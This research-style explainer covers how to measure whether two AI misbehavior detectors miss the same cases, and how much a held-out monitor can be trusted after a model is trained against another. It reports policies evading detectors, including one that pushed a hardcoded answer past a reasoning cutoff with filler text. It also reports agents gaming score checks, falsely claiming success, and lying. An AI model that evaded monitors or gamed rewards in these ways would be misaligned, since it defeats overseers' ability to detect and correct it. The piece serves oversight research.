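# Measuring error correlation between two AI misbehavior detectors

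## What a second detector is for

An AI misbehavior detector is software that reads an AI model's work, or the model's internal state while it works, and scores how likely misbehavior is. Misbehavior can mean telling a user that an unfinished task is done, rigging a test, or hiding a flaw in code. Developers run detectors on deployed models to stop misbehavior before it does harm. They can also run them during training, where a high score lowers the reward. Reinforcement learning then shifts the model (called the "policy") toward behavior that gets low scores.

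A low score after such training may mean that the policy has stopped misbehaving, or that it has learned to misbehave in a way the detector misses. One remedy is to train against one detector, A, and keep a second, B, out of training to check the result. This check is useful only if B catches the misbehavior that A now misses.

### Kinds of detector

The detector is very often a language model itself. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, one frontier AI agent typically reviews another agent's actions and the reasoning text in which that agent plans them. The reviewing model gets a prompt that describes the misbehavior, then a transcript, and answers with a suspicion score.

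Some of these detectors read only outputs: the final answer, the code, and the commands the policy ran. Others also read the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. This text is unusually revealing because a policy that needs many steps to plan something bad mostly has to write them down, but it may become less revealing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) describes OpenAI research on two warning signs: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Better base models and some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase control over the chain of thought. Both signs are imperfect proxies, but the team expects the chain of thought to become harder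 to monitor as models scale.

A linear probe works on activations, the numbers that each layer of a language model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word), rather than on the wording itself. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The weights come from a logistic regression on labeled examples. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built such a probe to detect agents misleading users about everyday tasks like returning a purchase or clearing an inbox. They replayed transcripts through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, took the layer 27 activations for the tokens the agent had written, and used the highest token score as the score for the whole run. The activations therefore came from a model processing the transcript, not from the agent that wrote it.

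Large developers already combine detectors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system with activation probes at the bottom, a model-based reviewer above them, and further layers of automated investigation before people respond.

### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

A detector flags behavior that scores above a chosen threshold. A miss is misbehavior that scores below the threshold, and a false alarm is good behavior that scores above it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

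A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many cases. The AgentDecept detector reached 0.979 on false claims of success, tested on 37 runs that contained one and 295 that did not. With a threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9% of the runs with false claims. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. These false-alarm rates are per turn, and a run averages 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm can be higher. Whether two detectors both miss a case depends partly on the threshold chosen for each.

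Changing a language-model detector's prompt has much the same effect as moving its threshold. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, gave an agent a bookkeeping task with a visible completion score that it could inflate, for instance by dropping unfinished orders from the list. Of 60 episodes, 14 contained an attempt to game the score with a known trick and 35 were honest failures. The detector was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its threshold fixed at 0.5. With a prompt that listed two forbidden actions, it caught 13 of the 14 attempts and raised false alarms on 20 of the 35 failures. With a prompt that defined manipulation by its effect on the score, it caught 4 of the attempts and raised no false alarms on the failures. The AUROC barely differed (0.70 and 0.64), so the second prompt mostly moved the same weak detector to another point on the trade-off between catching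 attempts and avoiding false alarms.

### Why train against one and hold back the other

Developers routinely train against imperfect measures of good behavior, such as the ratings that people or AI judges give to a model's answers. The 2026 post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* credits these ratings with much of the good conduct of current models. Adding a misbehavior detector to the reward extends this practice, and sometimes it works. The post cites experiments by the research group FAR in which the outcome depended on the detector's quality. When the detector caught under about 70% of lies, policies learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. Lying fell below 25% when the detector caught over about 80% of lies, or when the training method kept the policy close to its honest starting point.

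A developer may be unable to tell from detector A's scores alone which outcome has occurred. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, show this with a small model learning to solve short programming problems. The reward depended on a test the model could read, so it could cheat by hardcoding the expected answer. One of their detectors cut off the model's reasoning after the first quarter, made it answer, and counted how often that answer matched the one it gave after reasoning in full. An early match is suspicious because a hardcoded answer needs no working out. They ran the training three times, changing only the random seed, and the detector's median score ended at exactly zero each time. But the share of programs that passed the visible test and failed the hidden ones was 9%, 13% and 93%. Models trained this way had learned to start with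 generic planning and filler, which pushed the hardcoded answer past the cutoff.

Hidden tests exposed the difference in that case. There may be no such test for a lie about whether a piece of research is sound, or for a subtle act of sabotage, so B has to take its place. Bronson Schoen makes this point in a comment quoted in the post, replying to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Nanda had argued that all training puts pressure on some proxy, and he saw no principled reason to allow this for behavior but forbid it for a model's internals. Schoen answered that everything depends on having a held-out detector. A developer who trains against behavior can still check the chain of thought, and then the activations. Once the activations are in the reward, nothing further upstream is left to check. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many techniques, and that nonlinear probes may still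 be fine if linear ones break. They disagree mostly about how far a failure in one detector spreads to others, which is an empirical question.

A developer can also accidentally train against a detector it meant to hold back. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders in some of its reinforcement learning had access to the models' chains of thought, in violation of company policy. Anthropic made the same mistake in 8% of episodes for three of its models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability afterward, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

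### Validating against a test and training against it

Matt MacDermott used a numerical example to argue for holding back a test. In his example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, one that pursues what its developers intend, but 90% of the ideas produce a misaligned model instead. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent because every misaligned model that fails is close, in the space of possible weights, to another misaligned model that passes.

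First the developer keeps the test out of training. They pick an idea at random, train a model, test it, throw it away if it fails and start again with another idea. In 1,000 such attempts the expected counts are:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Of the 180 models that pass, 90 are aligned, so a model that passes is aligned with probability 50%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds:

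$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. The second is the odds before testing.

The developer then adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. The 810 misaligned models that would have failed need only small weight changes to pass, and training makes those changes. Nearly every model now passes, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the probability that a passing model is aligned drops back to 10%. MacDermott presents this result as less certain than the earlier 50%, which follows from the setup. The 10% depends on a judgment about where gradient descent would go, since a new penalty could change the whole course of training.

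Real validation falls somewhere between these cases. Developers look at what scored well last time and try more of it, which puts some optimization pressure on the held-out test. MacDermott expects this to do much less damage than a penalty would, because in ordinary machine learning, overfitting to validation data is a milder problem than overfitting to training data.

One objection is that MacDermott's numbers are too optimistic. If 1% of models come out aligned, and aligned models pass only twice as often as misaligned ones, a pass raises the probability that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. MacDermott accepts this, but he was answering the narrower claim that a developer who detects misalignment must either pause AI development or train against the detector. Discarding the model is a third option, though a poor one when aligned models are very rare or good detectors are very hard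 to build. He also suggests that a few decent detectors could replace one very good one if they are independent. Passing seven independent tests that each double the odds would raise them from 1:99 to 128:99, a 56% probability that the model is aligned. If all seven tests err on the same models, the probability stays at about 2%.

A reply to MacDermott, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes his comparison. Retries cost money, and in his scenario only 18% of runs pass, so the developer needs between five and six on average. The retries are also not independent, because the same community thought up all the ideas, and each failure is evidence against the ones still untried. Training on a test may also raise the share of aligned models, especially early on, when a model is still too weak to fake the answer. If it raised that share from 10% to 60%, the developer would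 do better than MacDermott's 50% even if the test had become worthless. Neither post measures the size of this effect.

Training against A while holding B back is meant to produce a better policy through A and an accurate reading from B. This works only if B keeps its likelihood ratio on the policies that training against A produces. Suppose that after this training 100 of 1,000 models are still aligned, but misaligned models fail B only 30% of the time instead of 90%. Then 630 misaligned models pass B along with 90 aligned ones, so a model that passes has a 12.5% chance of being aligned. A developer who still relied on B's old error rates would put that chance at 50%.

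### Two meanings of "uncorrelated"

People who ask for uncorrelated detectors may want either of two properties. The first is independence on a fixed set of misbehavior cases, which means that B is no more or less likely to miss a case when A has missed it: P(B misses | A misses) = P(B misses). Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, both detectors miss 40, A alone misses 60, B alone misses 60, and neither misses the other 840. Each detector misses 100 cases, or one in ten. If they were independent, B would also miss one in ten of A's 100 misses, or 10 cases, but it misses 40.

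In Kezendirane's experiment, a stronger detector, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 of the 14 known attempts, including all 4 that the Llama detector caught under the same prompt. The weaker detector therefore added nothing on those cases. Kezendirane then scripted 25 episodes of a trick not mentioned in any prompt, in which the agent padded its list with extra orders. Gemini flagged none of them. The Llama detector, given the full log, flagged all 25, though its explanations described things that had not happened.

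The second property is survival under training, meaning that B still catches misbehavior after the policy has trained against A. The changed policy produces new cases, and the counts in the invented table (40, 60, 60 and 840) are compatible with three different outcomes for B. If training only made the old kinds of A's misses more common, in their old proportions, B would catch 60 in every 100. If the policy instead found a phrase that exploits a quirk of A's prompt and has no effect on B, B's catch rate would stay near 90%. If it learned to surround every cheat with reassuring comments that lower both scores, B would catch almost nothing.

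Testing whether detectors survive training also takes far more work than testing whether they are independent on fixed cases. To check ten detectors for independence, a developer scores one labeled set ten times and can then compare all 45 pairs. Testing survival takes a training run against each of the ten, with several repeats, because Zhou and Tao's cheating rates ranged from 9% to 93% depending on the random seed alone. A new policy or a new kind of task may require repeating all of this. Researchers have begun to measure survival directly by training a coding model against one detector and scoring its work with others, but few developers could do this for every pair they might use. They would much rather compare misses on a fixed set and infer survival from the result, which they can do only if independence on fixed cases predicts survival under training.

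## Joint miss rates and the statistics built on them

To compare misses on a fixed set, a developer runs both detectors on cases it knows to be misbehavior and counts four outcomes. For the invented pair of detectors, the counts are:

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| A catches | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The usual statistics are all computed from these four counts. Let *a* be the number of cases both detectors miss (40), *b* the number only A misses (60), *c* the number only B misses (60), *d* the number neither misses (840), and *n* the total. The miss rates are $p_A=(a+b)/n$ and $p_B=(a+c)/n$, both 10% here. If the detectors were independent, the same miss rates would give expected counts of 10, 90, 90 and 810 for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

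| Statistic | Formula | Worked table | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint miss rate | $a/n$ | 4% | 1% |
| Ratio to independence | $(a/n)/(p_A p_B)$ | 4 | 1 |
| Phi | $(ad-bc)/\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}$ | 0.33 | 0 |
| Odds ratio | $ad/bc$ | 9.3 | 1 |
| Yule's Q | $(ad-bc)/(ad+bc)$ | 0.81 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$ | 0.33 | 0 |
| Disagreement | $(b+c)/n$ | 12% | 18% |

In the formula for kappa, $p_o=(a+d)/n$ is the share of cases on which the detectors agree, and $p_e=p_Ap_B+(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$ is the share on which they would agree if they were independent.

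A Q of 0.81 suggests near-duplicates and a phi of 0.33 suggests two loosely related detectors, yet both describe the same 1,000 cases.

### What each statistic measures

If a developer acts whenever either detector raises a flag, the joint miss rate is the share of misbehavior that gets through. But it depends on both the detectors' individual miss rates and the correlation between their misses. Two independent detectors that each missed 20% of cases would also have a joint miss rate of 4%.

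Dividing the joint miss rate by the rate expected under independence separates the two, and the result is easy to explain, as in "four times as many shared misses as chance predicts." But the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger miss rate, so it is at most 10 in the worked table and 100 for two detectors that each miss 1%. It is also erratic when misses are rare. If each detector misses 10 cases in 1,000, the expected number of shared misses under independence is 0.1, so one shared miss gives a ratio of 10. Medical researchers use the same ratio to find diseases that occur together, and *Statistical methods for constructing disease comorbidity networks from longitudinal inpatient data* warns that it can be unduly large for rare diseases.

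Disagreement is the simplest statistic but the least informative about misses. It is zero both for two perfect detectors and for two that miss every case. A disagreement of 12% could come from detector A missing 120 of 1,000 cases and detector B missing none.

Phi is the Pearson correlation with each miss coded as 1 and each catch as 0. When the two miss rates are equal, phi is the fraction of the way B's miss rate rises from its overall value toward 100% on the cases A missed. Here B misses 10% of all cases but 40% of those A missed, which is a third of the way from 10% to 100%, so phi is 1/3. Kappa measures how far agreement between two raters exceeds chance, as a fraction of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. The detectors agree on 88% of cases and would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is 6/18, or 1/3. Phi and kappa are equal here only because the miss rates are equal.

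The odds ratio is B's odds of missing when A misses, divided by B's odds of missing when A catches. Here those odds are 40 to 60 and 60 to 840, so the odds ratio is 9.3. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, notes that rescaling the table's margins leaves the odds ratio unchanged. Suppose a developer collects ten times as many cases that A missed, and B misses the same share of them as before. The counts become 400, 600, 60 and 840. The odds ratio is still 9.3, but the joint miss rate rises to 21% and phi to 0.39. Yule's Q converts the odds ratio to a scale from −1 to 1 with the formula (OR − 1)/(OR + 1).

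In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) tested ten such statistics, which researchers had hoped to use to choose classifiers for voting teams. The ten included Q, phi, disagreement and the joint miss rate, which they call the "double fault". In simulated teams whose members were equally accurate and equally dependent on one another, all ten correlated strongly with the gain from voting. The correlations were weaker on real data, where they built 14,700 teams of three classifiers to tell benign from malignant breast masses. Across several ways of combining the classifiers, no measure had a rank correlation above 0.47 with the team's gain over its best member. For majority voting, the correlation for Q was 0.17 in absolute value.

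Kuncheva and Whitaker still recommended Q, mainly because it is easy to calculate and interpret. Shipp and Kuncheva found that only the double fault and a measure of case difficulty tracked the accuracy of majority voting reasonably well. This did not surprise them, because both measures are indirectly related to the team's accuracy. If a developer acts on a flag from either detector, the relationship is direct, because the joint miss rate is the pair's miss rate. The developer still needs that rate, although the other statistics can help explain it.

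### Leaving good behavior out

Kuncheva and Whitaker counted errors on all classes together, which suits a study of overall accuracy but gives misleading answers for misbehavior detectors. Suppose the developer adds 10,000 cases of good behavior to the worked table, and each detector independently raises a false alarm on 1% of them. We would expect one shared false alarm and 99 by each detector alone. Counting misses and false alarms together, the table then has 41 shared errors, 159 errors by each detector alone, and 10,641 cases with no error. Although the misses haven't changed, phi has fallen from 0.33 to 0.19, while the odds ratio has risen from 9.3 to 17 and the ratio to independence from 4 to 11.

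Correlating verdicts instead of errors is even more misleading. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of misbehavior and raise false alarms on 1% of good behavior, and their errors are independent within each class. Across the 11,000 cases, both flag 811, each flags 189 that the other passes, and both pass 9,811. Phi is 0.79. The verdicts agree because both detectors are usually right, so a developer looking for a low correlation would reject B because of its accuracy.

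A table that pools misses and false alarms still makes these independent detectors look correlated. They share 11 errors where their overall error rates predict 3.6, because misbehavior is harder for both of them than good behavior. Differences in difficulty within the misbehavior set have the same effect. False alarms need a separate table, and they matter for cost because acting on either detector's flag nearly doubles the false-alarm rate here, to 1.99%.

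### Unequal miss rates

Suppose now that A misses 100 of 1,000 cases and B misses only 20, all of them among A's 100. With these miss rates the detectors could not be more strongly dependent, yet phi is only 0.43. When B has the lower miss rate, the ceiling on phi is

$$\phi_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p_B(1-p_A)}{p_A(1-p_B)}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times 0.90}{0.10\times 0.98}}\approx 0.43$$

In a medical example from *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables* (Olivier and Bell, 2013), two groups are of equal size, and phi between group and death can reach 1 only if half of all patients die. The odds ratio does not have this limit.

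Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024) argue in *Measuring Dependence between Events* that this happens because phi measures how close two events are to being the same event, not how dependent they are. They call dependence perfect when one event never happens without the other, as with B's misses in the nested example. They illustrate the difference with a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died. Phi between vaccination and survival is only 0.23, while Q is 0.86. They recommend Q or the little-known Cole's coefficient. For positive dependence, Cole's coefficient is the excess of joint misses over chance divided by the largest excess the miss rates allow. It is 0.33 in the worked table and 1 in the nested example, where Q is also 1.

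These measures correct phi's fault, but a developer who relies on them can still choose the wrong detector. In the nested example, B catches 80 of the 100 cases that A missed, and the joint miss rate is 2%. In the worked table, B catches 60 of them, and the joint miss rate is 4%. Yet choosing the version of B with the lower Q or the lower Cole's coefficient would mean choosing the worse one. The share of A's misses that B catches is more useful for that choice.

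Kezendirane's two detectors are a real nested pair, since Gemini's 5 misses on the 14 known attempts were all among Llama's 10. Phi is 0.47, the highest value possible given how many attempts each detector missed, and Q is 1. The odds ratio is infinite because one count is zero. *CFA with binary variables in small samples* uses a common repair, adding 0.5 to every count, which gives an odds ratio of 9 here. But with only 14 attempts, if Gemini's five misses had fallen at random, there was a 13% chance that Llama would have missed all five too. So the perfect Q is weak evidence that the two detectors share a blind spot.

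### Agreement when both are wrong

Much of the evidence that language models make the same mistakes uses a different statistic. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the models did so 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

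This is a reason to expect shared misses from detectors built on language models, but the rate of agreement when both are wrong is useless for yes-or-no verdicts. Two detectors that miss the same case have both called it innocent, so they agree on 100% of their shared misses, whether they share 1 miss in 1,000 cases or 100.

Kim and colleagues used another method for a task with numerical ratings, and it applies better to detectors. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, and correlated the results between models. A developer whose detectors give suspicion scores can similarly correlate A's scores with B's, using only misbehavior cases.

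Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), a measure that corrects for accuracy and has the same form as kappa. For plain yes-or-no verdicts, it reduces to an older measure, error consistency, which is kappa applied to whether each answer was right or wrong, so on the worked table it is again 0.33.

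CAPA differs from kappa when the models give probabilities. For each case, it uses the chance that two verdicts would match if each were drawn at random from its model's probabilities. This avoids treating scores of 0.49 and 0.51 as opposites, but it can also give identical detectors a low CAPA. If two copies of one detector score half the misbehavior cases at 0.9 and the other half at 0.5, the average chance of a match is 0.66 and the match expected by chance is 0.58, so CAPA is (0.66 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.19. With a threshold at 0.6, the copies share every miss and kappa is 1. CAPA also needs scores that behave like probabilities, and many suspicion scores do not.

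With this measure, Goel and colleagues found, as Kim's team did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). The judges were grading exam answers rather than looking for misbehavior, but a detector built from the same kind of model as the policy could well be lenient in the same way.

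### The tetrachoric correlation

Phi and the other statistics describe verdicts, and verdicts depend on thresholds. The tetrachoric correlation is an attempt to recover the relation between the scores behind them. It assumes that on misbehavior cases the two scores, after suitable rescaling, follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ. Each detector's miss rate fixes its threshold, or cutoff, on this scale: a miss rate of 10% puts it 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. The only unknown left is ρ, and a computer searches for the value that reproduces the joint miss rate:

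$$\Phi_2\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A),\,\Phi^{-1}(p_B);\,\rho\right)=\frac{a}{n}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a miss rate into a cutoff, and $\Phi_2$ is the probability that both scores fall below their cutoffs. For the worked table, ρ is 0.61. *CFA with binary variables in small samples* gives an approximation based on the odds ratio, which comes to 0.63.

The tetrachoric correlation is larger than phi because cutting each score into "miss" and "catch" throws away most of the information about how the scores move together. How much it throws away depends on where the cut falls. Suppose the developer keeps the same two detectors, with ρ fixed at 0.61, and only moves the thresholds:

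| Each detector misses | Joint miss rate | Ratio to independence | Phi | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 1.4 | 0.42 | 6 |
| 10% | 4% | 4 | 0.33 | 9.3 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 20 | 0.19 | 30 |

With stricter thresholds, the detectors look less dependent by phi and far more dependent by the ratio or the odds ratio. When two detector pairs have different miss rates, which pair looks more dependent can therefore depend on the statistic. The tetrachoric correlation avoids this problem if the normal assumption is right, but a developer can't test that assumption from the table of misses alone, because some value of ρ fits any such table perfectly. A developer who has the raw scores can test it by checking whether ρ stays the same as the thresholds move.

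### Three or more detectors

With two detectors, the miss rates and phi determine the joint miss rate exactly:

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_Ap_B+\phi\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

In the worked table this is 0.01 + 0.33 × 0.09, or 4%. With three detectors, the individual miss rates and pairwise phis don't determine the joint miss rate. If a detector C also misses 100 cases and shares 40 misses with A and 40 with B, every pair has the same table and the same phi, but the number of cases all three miss can be anything from 0 to 40. It is 40 if C misses all 40 of the cases that A and B both miss, and 0 if C misses none of them.

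To predict how many cases all the detectors miss, a researcher has to assume something about how the detectors are related beyond pairs. One option is a Gaussian copula, which extends the normal model to all of them. It predicts that all three detectors miss about 23 cases in 1,000, and that ten such detectors would all miss about 4. Another option is a common shock model, in which every detector misses a certain set of cases and the detectors are independent on the rest. If that set is 3.6% of cases and each detector misses 6.7% of the others, every pair still matches the worked table, but three detectors all miss 36 cases in 1,000, and so do ten. A developer who buys a tenth detector because of pairwise correlations is assuming that the Gaussian copula is the right model.

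Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested such predictions on 67 models from 21 providers, using 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to the tetrachoric correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. A simpler version with one average correlation predicted 2.1%. It was accurate for two models, but its underestimate grew with the number of models, reaching a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. A common shock would produce this pattern. Chen also reports that an earlier version of the analysis mistakenly used the average phi instead of the tetrachoric correlation. That lowered the prediction to 0.16% and made the observed rate appear to be 32 times the predicted rate.

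In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (February 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the same kind of statistical model. They turned 4,183 medical exam questions into 8,366 true-or-false ones and gave them to 12 AI models. They then fitted a latent correlation to each pair of AI models, simulated errors from the resulting copula, and counted how many AI models failed together on each question. The simulated counts closely matched the real ones. The fitting guaranteed a match for pairs but not for larger groups, so the match for larger groups supports the copula.

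The two results conflict less than they appear to. Any shortfall is likely to be smaller with 12 models than with 67, and a good match across the whole range of counts can hide an error in the rare cases where every model fails. The question format also matters. Chen gave 52 models 130 multiple-choice graduate science questions and found none that every model got wrong. When 79 of those questions were asked again without answer options, all the models failed the same 10. A model that guesses among options is sometimes right by luck, which makes joint failures less common.

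Detector verdicts are true-or-false, like the answers to Turkmen's questions, but detectors probably benefit less from lucky guesses. A detector that finds nothing suspicious normally labels the case innocent instead of guessing, so all the detectors can miss the same well-hidden cheat. Neither study included misbehavior detectors, and until a study does, counting joint misses directly is the safe course for three or more detectors.

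### How many cases it takes

Joint misses between good detectors are rare, so direct counts can give uncertain estimates of the joint miss rate. The standard way to express this uncertainty is a Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains every true rate that the observed count does not rule out. A 95% interval rules out a rate if, at that rate, a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. For the 40 joint misses in 1,000 cases, the interval runs from 2.9% to 5.4%, well above the 1% expected under independence. Four joint misses in 100 cases give the same 4% rate, but the interval runs from 1.1% to 9.9%. Kezendirane's two detectors jointly missed 5 of 14 attempts, which gives an interval of 13% to 65%. Even Chen's 17 shared failures in 330 give an interval of 3.0% to 8.1%.

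A count of zero also has an upper bound. If the true joint miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no joint miss in *n* cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 cases produce no joint misses, the upper bound on the joint miss rate is about 1%. A two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% at each end, puts it at 1.2%. Whether 1% is reassuring depends on how often each detector misses. If each misses 10%, independence predicts a joint miss rate of 1%, so finding no joint misses suggests that the detectors overlap no more than chance predicts. If each misses 2%, independence predicts 0.04%, and the bound is 25 times as high. A joint miss rate of 0.5%, more than 12 times the independent rate, would still produce no joint misses in 300 cases about 22% of the time. Lowering the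 bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no joint misses.

Statistics computed from joint miss counts are at least as noisy as the counts themselves. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals for the kappa-type measure that researchers use to compare image classifiers with people. The gap between humans and machines was probably real, but the measure was too noisy to distinguish one model from another. A developer ranking 45 pairs of detectors by kappa on a few hundred cases would have the same problem, and the top pair may rank first by chance.

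All these intervals also assume that the cases are independent draws from the kind of misbehavior the developer cares about. Three hundred rewordings of ten tricks are closer to ten independent cases than to 300. If both detectors catch all ten tricks, the joint miss rate could still be as high as 26% by the formula for ten cases.

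## How the choice of test cases changes the result

The worked table describes two detectors on one set of cases. On another set, the same detectors' errors could look independent or almost identical, mainly because some misbehavior is hard for nearly any detector to catch.

### Why detectors built separately miss the same cases

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. For critical systems such as flight controls, they had separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote on the answer. They hoped that versions written independently would also fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why this is unlikely, and its argument applies to detectors almost unchanged.

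Imagine all the detectors a developer might have built for a job, and let *t(x)* be the share of them that miss case *x*. A blatant cheat has a *t* near 0 and a well-hidden one has a *t* near 1. Now pick two of these detectors at random. On any single case their misses are independent, so the chance that both miss it is *t(x)*². Over a whole set of cases, the joint miss rate is the average of these squares:

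$$P(\text{both miss})=E[t^2]=(E[t])^2+\mathrm{Var}(t)$$

The average of *t* is each detector's expected miss rate, so the first term on the right is the rate of shared misses expected under independence. The second term is the variance of difficulty across cases, which is zero only if every case is equally hard. Otherwise the average pair shares more misses than expected under independence, even if the two detectors have no code, data or designers in common.

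Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

The worked table can arise in the same way. Suppose *t* is 0.4 for a quarter of the misbehavior cases and 0 for the rest. The mean of *t* is 0.1, the variance is 0.03, and the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.03, or 4%. The expected counts are:

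| | Both miss | Only A misses | Only B misses | Neither misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hard cases | 40 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| 750 easy cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| All 1,000 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 840 |

The detectors' misses are independent among the hard cases, with a phi of 0 and an odds ratio of 1, and neither detector misses an easy case. Yet across all 1,000 cases, phi is 0.33 and the odds ratio is 9.3. This is because any case A misses must be hard, which raises B's chance of missing it from 10% to 40%.

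A developer can therefore change the statistics without touching either detector, just by changing the share of hard cases:

| Share of hard cases | Each detector misses | Joint miss rate | Phi | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.39 | 54 |
| 25% | 10% | 4% | 0.33 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 20% | 8% | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 40% | 16% | 0 | 1 |

The detectors' errors look strongly correlated on a test set full of obvious cheats and independent on a set of only hard cases. B catches 60% of A's misses in every row only because all the misses in this example come from a single group of cases. If the missed cases varied in difficulty, that share would also change with the test set.

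Even a small group of hard inputs can remove most of the benefit of redundancy. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would cut failures by a factor of more than 100,000. With the varying difficulty Eckhardt and Lee assumed, the factor is about 100.

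These results are averages over all the pairs of programs a developer might have built. A particular pair can do better or worse, and its two programs may even fail on entirely different inputs. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) concluded that developers must measure the dependence between versions, because they can't assume independence and can rarely estimate *t(x)* for a new project.

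### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and checked their answers against those of a 28th program that they trusted to be correct.

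Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, which failed on 936 tests in all, failed on every one of those 323. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

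Some of the shared failures came from shared misunderstandings. To check whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This mistake made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. In another common mistake, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when precision is limited. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of it, but only eight tests caused failures from this mistake in more than one program. Two detectors with the same blind spot could likewise share many misses or few, depending on how the rest of each detector works.

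Redundancy still helped in the experiment. Littlewood and colleagues point out that three-program teams that decided by vote were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some teams did worse than some single programs.

Neural networks can have the same problem. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained image classifiers to see whether redundant networks could make self-driving cars easier to test. Even networks with separate training data and different architectures and starting weights had an error correlation close to 0.60. A special training objective could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made the individual networks less accurate.

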